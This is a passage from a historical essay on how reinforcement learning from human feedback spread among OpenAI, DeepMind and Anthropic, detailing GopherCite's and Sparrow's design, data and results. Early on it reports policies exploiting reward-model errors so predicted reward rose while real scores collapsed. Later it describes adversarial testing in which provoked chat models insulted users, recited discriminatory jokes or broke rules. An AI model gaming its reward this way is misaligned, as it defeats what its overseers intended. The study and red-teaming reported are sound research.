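OpenAI later trained its 2020 summariser and InstructGPT in the same order, first by imitation and then from comparisons. The joint paper of 2017 has no imitation stage, so that stage entered RLHF research through a paper led by DeepMind. OpenAI didn't necessarily borrow it, since two OpenAI researchers co-wrote the DeepMind-led paper and the idea was not new. Ibarz and colleagues mention that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had learned from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning.

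The paper also contains an early demonstration of over-optimisation. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies against them. In three games the policy exploited errors in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Stiennon and colleagues found the same thing with summaries two years later. When labellers kept judging fresh clips throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting failures of this kind, and they recommended keeping a person in the loop. OpenAI's language researchers drew the opposite lesson from their 2019 experiments and switched to collecting labels in large batches.

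### An agenda for reward modelling

In the same month, November 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers explained what they wanted the method for. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They divide the problem into learning what the user wants, using a reward model, and learning how to achieve it, using reinforcement learning. The paper's authors include Martic and Legg but nobody from OpenAI.

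Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. But some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone, so they propose training assistants to help. If a model wrote a fantasy novel, for example, a person would have to read the whole book to give a single piece of feedback. The researchers would therefore first train simpler models to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, so that the person could judge the novel much faster. The novel-writing model might later help to judge something harder still. They call this recursive reward modelling, and they don't know whether the assistants' mistakes would shrink or accumulate from one round to the next.

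These ideas were close to OpenAI's. Leike and colleagues describe their scheme as an instance of iterated amplification, which Christiano and co-authors published the same year. They defend it with an analogy from computer science that they credit to Irving. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, and a judge with limited time can settle even harder questions if a second player can respond to each proposed solution. Irving had used this analogy to argue for debate, and Leike and colleagues use it to argue that assisted judging could cover a very wide range of tasks.

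DeepMind therefore used the same method as OpenAI, RLHF, for the same reasons, and those reasons cannot be credited to either lab alone. The agenda's examples also included language tasks, such as summarising a novel. But the successes that Leike and colleagues could cite in 2018 came from Atari games, simulated movement and small grid-based worlds.

### Following instructions in virtual worlds

DeepMind's human-feedback researchers turned to language in 2019, but inside simulations. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls working that year with Leike and Martic on training virtual characters to follow written instructions, using both imitation and human feedback. The three belonged to a safety team that Legg had founded. He had also set up a separate team to work directly on general AI, and that team trained characters in simulated worlds. According to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought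 seriously about general AI mostly believed that it would need a body, even if only a virtual one.

Jack Rae, who later led work on DeepMind's first very large language model, was already publishing research on language models there in 2019, though this was separate from the human-feedback work. Ngo therefore overgeneralizes when he recalls, with a caveat about his memory, that everyone at DeepMind who worked on language at the time did so in game-like settings.

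A larger team, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, then took up the virtual characters and first reported on this work in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). Pairs of people met in a simulated playroom, where one typed a request or a question and the other responded. The group recorded 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of interaction in total, and trained agents to imitate them. The best agent succeeded in 59% of live tests with people, while people succeeded more than 90% of the time.

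The group planned from the start to train on human judgements, and cited the 2017 paper as one way to do it. It put this off because it would take too much of people's time. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing one to reward. Comparing bad attempts with slightly better ones would help, but the group expected progress to stall early on. It argued that the agent should first learn by imitation until it was good enough for feedback to be informative. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) improved the imitation and again left learning from rewards for later.

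That stage came in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which the group, by now called the Interactive Agents Team, published in the month ChatGPT was released. Raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress towards the person's request or slipped back. The team could not just copy the comparisons of 2017, because two five-minute episodes may involve different rooms, requests and conversations, which makes it hard to say which is better. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, whereas OpenAI's summarisation data of 2020 contained about 65,000 comparisons. Marking a moment in a video is presumably quicker than choosing between two summaries, but DeepMind was clearly willing to pay for human feedback on a large scale.

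The team treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment in the same episode. Its reward model assigns every moment a utility, which is used as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the utility is 0 when someone asks the agent to put a cup on a shelf and 1.5 once the agent has picked up the cup. The model then gives an 82% probability that a rater would prefer the later moment, and the agent gets a reward of 1.5. If it drops the cup and the utility returns to 0, its reward is −1.5. The rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the starting one, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the cup and dropping it.

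Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than live partners could provide, so the team replayed a person's recorded requests in a copy of the original room and let the agent act freely. The agent couldn't learn real back-and-forth conversation this way because the recordings couldn't respond to its questions. It also kept learning to imitate people throughout this stage.

In live tests, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time. This was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures) and significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. On a fixed set of difficult requests, human raters also preferred it to an imitation-only agent more than twice its size. When the team collected feedback on tower-building, retrained the agent, and repeated the process, the second version scored higher than people did. The gains were larger on tasks that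 involved moving objects than on answering questions.

The paper's core method, fitting a reward model to comparisons and running reinforcement learning against it, comes from the joint work of 2017. The paper shows little sign of borrowing from OpenAI's later additions. The team cites OpenAI's language papers, but the comparisons between moments were new, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was one of DeepMind's own. The team also kept training the agent on human examples instead of using a KL penalty, as OpenAI did. This work and OpenAI's language models therefore appear to have built on the 2017 paper separately. Staff movement from OpenAI doesn't explain the project either, since Irving is not among its 19 contributors.

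Habryka had asked for RLHF teams whose members were not entangled with Christiano. This team comes close, since none of its members had worked on the 2017 paper and its visible link to him is a method that DeepMind colleagues had helped to develop. But its work was very different from building a chatbot. Its main agent operated in a simulated house and had 71 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

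### When Irving moved, and the memo he brought

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is inconsistent about when Irving came to DeepMind. Hao writes that he joined in October 2019, but also that his arrival roughly coincided with the launch of GPT-3 to customers, which was in June 2020.

The other evidence supports October 2019. Irving was still at OpenAI on 24 April that year, when he gave a talk whose slides are titled *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues still listed him there in September. According to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind that *What just happened?* quotes at length, Irving arrived knowing that OpenAI had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he could not say so openly. This would not have been a secret in June 2020, because OpenAI had by then announced GPT-3, which was more than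 a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

Hao and Mallaby agree that Irving brought a document with him to DeepMind. Mallaby calls it a paper, titled "Language Is Enough", that Irving had written at OpenAI and reproduced for his new colleagues. Hassabis thought language had limited value on its own because it lacked "grounding", a connection to the things words refer to. Irving replied that people are grounded and their writing contains much of what they have learned about the world, so a model could learn a great deal from text alone. The later success of language models has largely proved him right.

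Irving's view came partly from his experience at OpenAI, where Mallaby quotes him as saying that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions until they decided to "just make the language models stronger". His wider views on safety also owed a lot to his time there. Irving wrote in an online comment that there was no long period when he had developed views but had not yet spent months talking to Christiano. He added that he had arrived with different tools and intuitions, particularly about numerical algorithms. Before OpenAI, he had worked at Google Brain, where he co-led a project on proving theorems with neural networks, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography published by the AI safety organisation LawZero.

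Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage quoted by a reviewer, that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. The reviewer concludes that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how predictably models improve with size, and fell behind for a while as a result. Ngo remembers DeepMind paying relatively little attention to GPT-2.

Leike had already made a related argument inside DeepMind, with little success. Ngo recalls that in a 2019 presentation to the safety team, Leike predicted general AI in about six years because he expected existing methods to keep improving with scale. As far as Ngo could tell, Legg was almost the only other person at DeepMind who agreed. Mallaby thinks Irving was more persuasive because he had seen a rival's research from the inside. If so, Irving's colleagues were responding to OpenAI's progress as well as to his argument, months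 before the public saw GPT-3.

### Gopher

Mallaby writes that "Irving's arrival tipped the balance at DeepMind". Hao gives more of the credit to GPT-3, which she says led the laboratory to put more resources into language models. The dates are consistent with both accounts. According to Ngo, Irving and Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model of this kind, in 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, mentions that the team assembled the model's training text about a year before TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was published in September 2021. That puts the data work in the second half of 2020, close to a year after Irving's memo and soon after GPT-3's launch. Most likely, Irving won over some colleagues in late 2019, and GPT-3 then made it much easier to get computing power. Both influences came from OpenAI, since Irving had worked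 there and GPT-3 was its model.

Irving argued for the project and also worked on it. The paper's list of contributions includes him under model design, low-precision training (storing numbers with fewer digits to save memory), dialogue and research advice. Rae appears under even more headings, including the training data and the coordination of results. The finished model had 280 billion parameters.

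The paper calls the development of safe AI "a central motivation" for the work, and its reasoning follows the plans that Irving, Christiano and Leike had published in 2018. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all need models that can follow a human discussion, so testing them requires highly capable language models. Irving was still pursuing this goal in 2022. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about three of his DeepMind projects, and the introduction presented all three as steps towards debate.

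Ngo remembers another safety argument from that time, that language models were a less dangerous route to general AI than reinforcement learning, DeepMind's specialty. He suspects that people who said this were rationalising. He argues that if they were afraid of reinforcement learning, they should have hesitated to apply it to language models. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because a person could reasonably worry more about an agent that learns everything by trial and error in a simulated world than about a text model that a KL penalty holds close to its original behaviour. But Ngo is right that the argument was convenient for a laboratory that had fallen behind.

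Gopher did not use RLHF. To make it converse, the team wrote an opening text describing a respectful, polite assistant and let the model continue it. They also trained a version on about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dialogue collected from the web. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the prompted version and the dialogue-trained version equally often. This counts a little against the view that imitation would have done as well as human feedback, although the web dialogues, unlike the examples OpenAI used, were not written to show good answers.

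The prompted model made serious mistakes. Asked who had won the women's US Open in 2021, it named Naomi Osaka instead of Emma Raducanu, and it later expressed no doubt about its answers. In a parallel project, researchers used Gopher to write questions meant to provoke the chat version, which insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes in response. By December 2021, DeepMind had a fluent chat model that its developers could not make reliable by prompting. The paper lists OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 work on human feedback among the relevant earlier experiments, along with the summariser that Böhm and colleagues built.

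### What Irving added, and who went the other way

DeepMind had helped to invent RLHF and had published three substantial papers on it before Irving arrived. He brought the conviction that language models were the right place to use it, and practical experience of training them on human comparisons, which DeepMind's work on games could not provide.

People and ideas also moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Ngo says Leike moved in 2021, and the InstructGPT paper drew on the agenda Leike had written at DeepMind. Ngo left DeepMind in 2020 to do research at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2021. A footnote in *Scaling Language Models* shows that at least one contributor to Gopher had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

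The exchange affected the two laboratories differently, however. Leike strengthened work already under way at OpenAI, which had been training language models on human feedback for several years. When Irving joined DeepMind, human feedback and language modelling were separate activities there, and he had reason to combine them.

### DeepMind without Irving

If Irving had never gone to DeepMind but OpenAI had released the same models on the same dates, DeepMind would probably still have built something like Gopher, perhaps several months later. It would still have had the RLHF method, an agenda that called for assistants able to summarise and criticise, and Rae's experience with language models. If Hao is right, GPT-3's release in mid-2020 would also still have led DeepMind to spend more on language models.

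It is less clear that anyone would then have trained it on human feedback. Leike was the obvious person to do so, but he left in 2021. The Interactive Agents Team had the labellers and the skills, but was busy with its virtual house. Hassabis probably would not have ordered it, since he later said he had not expected the approach behind Sparrow to work.

ChatGPT came out two months after Sparrow, and Hao reports that Google's leaders responded by merging DeepMind with Google Brain to build a competitor. DeepMind already understood RLHF, so even without Irving it would not have needed long to apply it to a chat model once Google demanded one. On these assumptions, Irving's move brought DeepMind's work on dialogue forward by about a year at most. His counterfactual contribution was therefore fairly small, even though he had a large part in DeepMind's actual work.

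The answer changes if OpenAI had never worked on language models at all, because DeepMind would have lacked Irving's memo, the example of GPT-3 and the pressure from ChatGPT. The best guide to the work that would have remained is the Interactive Agents Team, which announced in 2020 that it would follow imitation learning with training on human judgements, and published the results in late 2022. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names large models trained on internet data as a direction for future work, and suggests borrowing ideas from dialogue research at Anthropic and from DeepMind's own work on Sparrow. At that pace, DeepMind's work on virtual worlds would have led to a chat assistant some years after 2022, if at all. Rae's research on text might have led to one sooner, but by Ngo's account DeepMind had made no concerted push for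 large language models before Irving arrived.

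## How Sparrow was built and where each part came from

In 2022 DeepMind applied RLHF to its language models in two systems. GopherCite, published in March, answered single questions and supported each answer with a quotation from the web. Sparrow, published in September, could hold a conversation, and its developers reused much of GopherCite's method and some of its data. Both teams named their sources at most steps, so we can see which parts of Sparrow its developers credited to OpenAI.

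### GopherCite

A labeller who doesn't know the answer to a question can't easily tell a correct answer from a convincing invention. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, addressed this by making the model show its evidence. Their model, GopherCite, is a version of Gopher that sends the user's question to Google Search, reads long extracts from the results, and writes an answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages. While it writes the quotation, the software allows only words that match the page exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can still choose a misleading one.

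OpenAI had trained WebGPT on human demonstrations. Menick and colleagues avoided paying for these by putting a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt, generating tens of thousands of answers, and asking contractors to pick out the good ones. They then trained Gopher to imitate about 5,000 of these. Contractors also compared answers in pairs, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 comparisons. They then trained Gopher against the reward model with a KL penalty. The team went through this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that needed longer explanations.

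After training, GopherCite could also use the reward model to score up to 64 answers to a question and show only the one with the highest score, a technique called reranking. If even the best score was low, it could reply "I don't know".

To test GopherCite, contractors judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers and evidence chosen by human annotators passed 83.5% of the time on the factual questions. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions it was least confident about, its pass rates rose to 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

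With reranking, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on the Reddit questions from 58% to 67%, but a version trained only by imitation did slightly better on the factual questions, at 80% against 75%. The samples were small enough that either gap could be due to chance. These results give some support to Christiano's view that cruder methods could have replaced RLHF, although the reranking still depended on a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

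GopherCite also did no better on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA. A web page can support a false claim, for instance because the page describes a fictional world.

Menick and colleagues write that GopherCite's training follows the joint 2017 paper and OpenAI's language papers of 2019 and 2020. They say their setup for the reward model and reinforcement learning mirrors the joint paper's in particular, but that researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade. They credit the KL penalty to Jaques, to Simon Schmitt and others, and to Ziegler and colleagues. GopherCite therefore shares an origin with OpenAI's models, and its developers also drew on OpenAI's later papers.

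The idea of citing web pages is harder to trace. OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, three months before GopherCite, and Menick and colleagues call the two projects partly concurrent. WebGPT learned to write its own search queries and could search several times, while GopherCite searched for the user's exact question and read much longer extracts. These differences suggest that two teams were working on the same problem at about the same time.

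### How Sparrow worked

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, which was newer than Gopher and a quarter of its size. To make it converse, they wrote a sample conversation for it to continue. In it, an assistant called Sparrow answers questions politely, declines to give political opinions and tells someone with a tingling leg to ask a doctor. Chinchilla with this prompt produced the first answers for people to judge and was the baseline for later tests.

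The raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They did two main kinds of work. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible next lines. A model wrote the user's lines as well as the assistant's, and raters judged both. In the other, a rater saw a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then marked whether the model had broken it.

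DeepMind collected 14,576 of these adversarial conversations. The preference data contained about 73,000 comparisons, nearly a third of them from GopherCite. Raters choosing among three answers agreed on the best one only 67% of the time. Glaese and colleagues were not very worried, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers had shown that a model could learn from such noisy judgements.

The team trained two kinds of reward model on the data. The preference model gives each answer a score, using the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. The team added a random answer from another conversation to every comparison, which trained the model to give off-topic replies lower scores. The rule model takes as input a conversation, a rule in plain English and a question about whether Sparrow followed the rule. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes". Because the rule is part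 of the input, a single model can handle all the rules.

When a user writes to Sparrow, it drafts eight replies. It writes four without looking anything up. It also makes two searches, takes two results from each, and writes one reply based on each result. The reward models then choose among the eight. If $r$ is a reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score and $p_i$ is the probability that the reply keeps rule $i$, its combined score is

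$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\,\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores. In an invented example with only two rules, one reply scores 1 point above average and has a 90% chance of following each rule, so its combined score is 0.73 × 0.9, or 0.66. A more appealing reply scores 2 points above average but has a 90% chance of following the first rule and only a 20% chance of following the second, so its combined score is 0.88 × 0.42, or 0.37. Sparrow shows the first reply.

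Averaging makes each rule matter less as the list grows. With 23 rules, a reply with a 1% chance of following one rule and certain to follow the others would lose only about 18% of its score.

Reranking takes extra computation for every answer, so the team also trained Sparrow to write better replies. They first trained Chinchilla to imitate lines that raters had preferred, along with good replies from adversarial conversations in which the model had followed the rules. At this stage, InstructGPT had instead learned from answers written by contractors.

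The team then trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning. The reward for a reply was its preference score plus its average rule score, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. They again used a KL penalty. As Sparrow improved, raters judged its new answers, and the team added these judgements to the training data.

### The sources of each part

The table lists the sources that Glaese and colleagues credit. They include DeepMind's earlier work on using machines to write provocative questions, which the team reused to train Sparrow to handle hostile users.

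| Part of Sparrow | Credited source | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Opening conversation in the prompt | *Scaling Language Models* | DeepMind |
| Preference reward model | Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues; Menick and colleagues | OpenAI; DeepMind |
| Repeated rounds of data collection | Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI |
| "Helpful, honest, harmless" as the aim | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | Anthropic |
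| Evidence from web search | Menick and colleagues | DeepMind |
| Reranking | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*; Menick and colleagues; the LaMDA paper | Anthropic; DeepMind; Google |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogue | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Anthropic |
| Setup for reinforcement learning | Menick and colleagues; the work on provoking questions | DeepMind |
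| KL penalty | None named | – |

OpenAI is credited with two important parts of Sparrow, but DeepMind had helped develop an earlier version of each. The joint 2017 paper already used a Bradley–Terry reward model and collected new comparisons as the policy improved. OpenAI's language papers adapted these ideas to text. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, had labellers choose among four continuations, and most of Sparrow's new comparisons also offered four options.

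Glaese and colleagues adapted Anthropic's aim of "helpful, honest, harmless" for Sparrow. They replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods checked whether a claim had support and did not directly address honesty. OpenAI had also taken Anthropic's phrase for InstructGPT, so the shared aim is not evidence that DeepMind copied OpenAI.

### What Sparrow did differently from InstructGPT

Sparrow differs most from InstructGPT in what DeepMind asked people to judge. InstructGPT's labellers ranked whole answers, and a single ranking mixes every reason for liking or disliking an answer. Sparrow's raters also chose the answers they preferred, but they separately judged whether the model broke each of 23 rules. The developers could see from these judgements which rules the model was breaking and have raters collect more data on those. They could also change how much a rule counted without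 collecting new judgements.

Glaese and colleagues tested whether separate rules were better than a general instruction to avoid harm. They collected 1,078 conversations with prompted Chinchilla. In about half, raters tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged all the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for questions about specific harms and 0.37 for the question about harm in general.

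The separate rules also improved the reward model. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that broke none, it identified the one that broke a rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to detect that something was wrong. When the team halved the training data, these figures fell to 81% and 69%. But at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at harm in general turned up problems that no specific rule covered.

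Sparrow's use of rules drew little on OpenAI's work. The most similar system was Google's LaMDA, whose developers had also collected judgements on individual rules but did not train on each rule separately. The DeepMind team took most of the harms it considered from an earlier DeepMind survey of the risks of language models, and consulted an in-house lawyer on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice.

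Sparrow was trained partly through self-play, in which a model practises against itself. Whereas InstructGPT practised on prompts from a fixed collection, Sparrow wrote a reply, added it to the conversation, and later continued the same conversation as either the user or the assistant, for up to 12 lines. Conversations started with ordinary questions, real users' messages or machine-written attacks. Self-play sounds like an equally large change because DeepMind's game-playing programs had made it famous.

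In Sparrow's self-play, each line was rewarded immediately, based only on the reward models' score for that line. Sparrow got no extra reward when a reply improved the conversation later on. A Go program trained by self-play, by contrast, learns which early moves lead to a win. Self-play therefore gave Sparrow more varied conversations to practise on without changing its goal, which made it a useful but fairly shallow addition to OpenAI's procedure.

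The choice of training algorithm was an engineering decision. OpenAI used PPO, and DeepMind used advantage actor-critic (A2C). Both algorithms estimate how much reward to expect, then make the policy's choices more likely if the actual reward is higher and less likely if it is lower. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of answers and limits how far those steps can shift the policy's choices, while A2C takes only one step per batch.

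A2C came from a 2016 DeepMind paper co-written by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who also advised the Sparrow team. The joint 2017 paper had used A2C for the Atari games. DeepMind also tried V-MPO, a newer algorithm of its own, on Sparrow and found no significant improvement, which suggests that the exact choice of algorithm mattered little.

The frozen layers saved memory. Chinchilla has 80 layers, and reinforcement learning required five versions of the model at once: the policy, the original model for the KL penalty, and three reward models (two preference models and one rule model). All five shared the first 64 layers, which were frozen, and differed only in the last 16. By a rough count of layers, this took the memory of 1.8 full models instead of five. OpenAI had saved memory by using a reward model much smaller than its largest policy. Sharing layers let DeepMind use full-sized reward models,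 but the training method would have worked the same way without it.

### Results

Raters judged Sparrow's evidence the same way as GopherCite's. In a sample of 220 replies where Sparrow answered a factual question and cited evidence, the answer was plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Sparrow cited evidence in 84% of the replies that needed facts. Prompted Chinchilla met the same standard for plausibility and support 61% of the time when the team forced it to search. A version of Sparrow trained only by imitation, with the same reranking of eight replies, reached 76%, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for most of the improvement.

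Raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, although the evidence supported the two systems' answers at similar rates. Sparrow achieved this with a smaller model and four candidate answers instead of 16.

As a rougher check on truth, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They warned that anyone trying to get false answers from it could easily do so.

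Raters tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules and succeeded in 8% of conversations. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of the project, put the rate for prompted Chinchilla at roughly three times that. Training on preferences alone made people like the answers much more but also made the model break more rules. When the rule model and hostile conversations were added to the training, the model broke fewer rules and people still clearly preferred its answers to prompted Chinchilla's.

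Training reduced violations of some rules but not of those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support a bad answer. They had also collected less data on some of these rules to protect the raters. Many of the raters had never seen the rules when they chose the answers they preferred.

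Some biases grew. The team measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model's answers go against a stereotype as often as they fit one. On one test of gender stereotypes, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On questions where the right answer was "I don't know", the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of this seems to have happened because Sparrow had become less likely to say that it couldn't tell. A rule against stereotypes does little to prevent this, because each answer can look harmless on its own and the bias appears only across many answers.

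### Who built it

All 34 of Sparrow's authors listed DeepMind as their affiliation, and only Irving had been an author of an OpenAI paper on human feedback. None of the other 33 appears on the 2019 or 2020 papers, the InstructGPT paper or the WebGPT paper. Leike, Martic and Legg, who co-wrote the joint 2017 paper, are not among Sparrow's authors either. Whichever laboratory is credited with inventing RLHF, the team had to learn it from papers, code and colleagues.

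Irving was only one of Sparrow's 34 authors, but Ngo writes that he led its development, and the paper names him as one of three supervisors, with Lisa Anne Hendricks and Nat McAleese. The paper's list of contributions credits him with work on web search, evaluation, the ethics and operation of data collection, and the writing. It does not include him among those who built the reward models, the imitation stage or the reinforcement learning. McAleese worked on all of these and Amelia Glaese on most, and neither had an OpenAI paper on human feedback.

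Irving's influence is easier to see in the project's purpose. Glaese and colleagues say they chose dialogue partly to prepare for a time when AI systems would help people judge other AI systems. They cite Irving's debate proposal and the related schemes that Christiano and Leike published in 2018.

They illustrate the idea with their own discussion of one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked for help finding a boyfriend, then said they wanted someone like Sparrow. One researcher thought Sparrow had wrongly assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the reply was good. A third then noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", when it could have said it had no gender. If three experts need a conversation to judge one reply, a labeller working alone will miss things, and a capable model might raise the objections they miss. Debate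 is a more adversarial version of this.

### What the citations can prove

Sparrow's developers knew OpenAI's language papers well and used them. Glaese and colleagues write that they follow Stiennon and colleagues in collecting data repeatedly. This acknowledges the source at the step where they used it, which is good evidence of borrowing by the standard set out earlier.

However, citations don't establish whether a borrowed idea was necessary, or rule out sources that went uncited. Sparrow's reference list omits the joint 2017 paper, so anyone working only from that list would conclude that DeepMind had learned from OpenAI how to train reward models. But the GopherCite paper, published six months earlier, credited the same technique to the joint paper. Eight of GopherCite's 11 authors also worked on Sparrow, so they are unlikely to have forgotten where the technique came from. They probably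 cited the most recent and most similar work, as researchers often do.

The KL penalty is a similar case. Glaese and colleagues explain it in almost the same words as Menick and colleagues' GopherCite paper, but leave out the four citations that accompany the explanation there. We can't infer from the omission where DeepMind got the penalty.

Reference lists also leave out conversations. Glaese and colleagues thank Deep Ganguli, an author of both of Anthropic's early assistant papers, for comments on their draft, and Jack Rae for early brainstorming. The acknowledgements don't record what either person said, and either could have contributed more than a paper the team cited in passing.

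A better test of dependence is whether DeepMind could have found each part elsewhere. It could have found nearly all of Sparrow's method elsewhere, since the main steps had already appeared in the joint paper and in work by Ibarz and colleagues and by Jaques. The rules, the search and the training algorithm owed little or nothing to OpenAI. But DeepMind's own work had not shown that RLHF made large language models much better at tasks people cared about. OpenAI's 2020 paper showed this for summaries, and that result probably contributed more to Sparrow than any formula in the paper.

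### Why DeepMind did not release it

DeepMind's announcement of 22 September 2022 called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said this was because the team thought Sparrow had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He said they were not close to deciding whether it might end up in a general assistant or a specialised product. He was more interested in making it safer, and thought outside experts and the public should help choose its rules.

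ChatGPT came out two months later. By early 2023 Hassabis was talking about letting more people use Sparrow that year, according to The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* and Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). In an interview with the journalist Ruth Fulterer, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (2023), he said that Google and DeepMind had been researching similar systems without releasing them, and that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him. He still worried about false answers, especially to medical questions, but was considering a test version of a competing product.

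OpenAI clearly influenced DeepMind by example. DeepMind had already built a chatbot, Sparrow, with its own version of the human-feedback method, but within a few months OpenAI's success changed what DeepMind was willing to release. However, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT was Bard, not Sparrow. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes both as initial responses to ChatGPT that were "shelved or off-target", but Sparrow can't have been a response because DeepMind published it before ChatGPT came out.

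In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Hassabis explaining why he doubted the project: "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." The team went ahead anyway, and he concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Sparrow therefore isn't evidence that DeepMind's leadership had independently seen the value of RLHF for chatbots. The researchers pushed for it, and one of their three supervisors had led the same kind of work at OpenAI.

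His conclusion is also stronger than Sparrow's results support. Human feedback clearly helped, both in choosing examples to imitate and in ranking finished replies. The case for reinforcement learning is weaker, because adding it to imitation and reranking raised the score for quality of evidence by only two percentage points, well within the margin of error. It more clearly saved computation, because a model trained this way doesn't have to draft eight replies each time.

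## Anthropic's assistants and the staff who came from OpenAI

DeepMind was already working on human feedback when Irving arrived from OpenAI. Anthropic had no such earlier work, because people from OpenAI founded it in early 2021. By the time ChatGPT came out, Anthropic's researchers had published two papers on assistants and finished a chatbot, Claude, which the company had decided not to release.

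### Who came from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 to start Anthropic. Seven more OpenAI employees soon followed, according to Perrigo's Time magazine profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. In *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next*, Thompson (2023) names the seven founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All had worked at OpenAI, and five had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

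The staff who came from OpenAI were best known for making language models larger. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the founding team developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and the team then led the effort to train GPT-3. Fewer of them had published on human feedback. Only three of the 31 people who wrote Anthropic's two assistant papers are also credited on the main human-feedback papers that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote.

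| Paper | Authors who also signed Anthropic's assistant papers |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (with DeepMind) | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 (with DeepMind) | Dario Amodei |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Dario Amodei |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (InstructGPT) | Amanda Askell |

Only one of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper is also an author on Anthropic's papers. Anthropic hired the executive who oversaw this research and an engineer who worked on its early stages, but most of the team that refined the method stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere.

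### A prompted assistant

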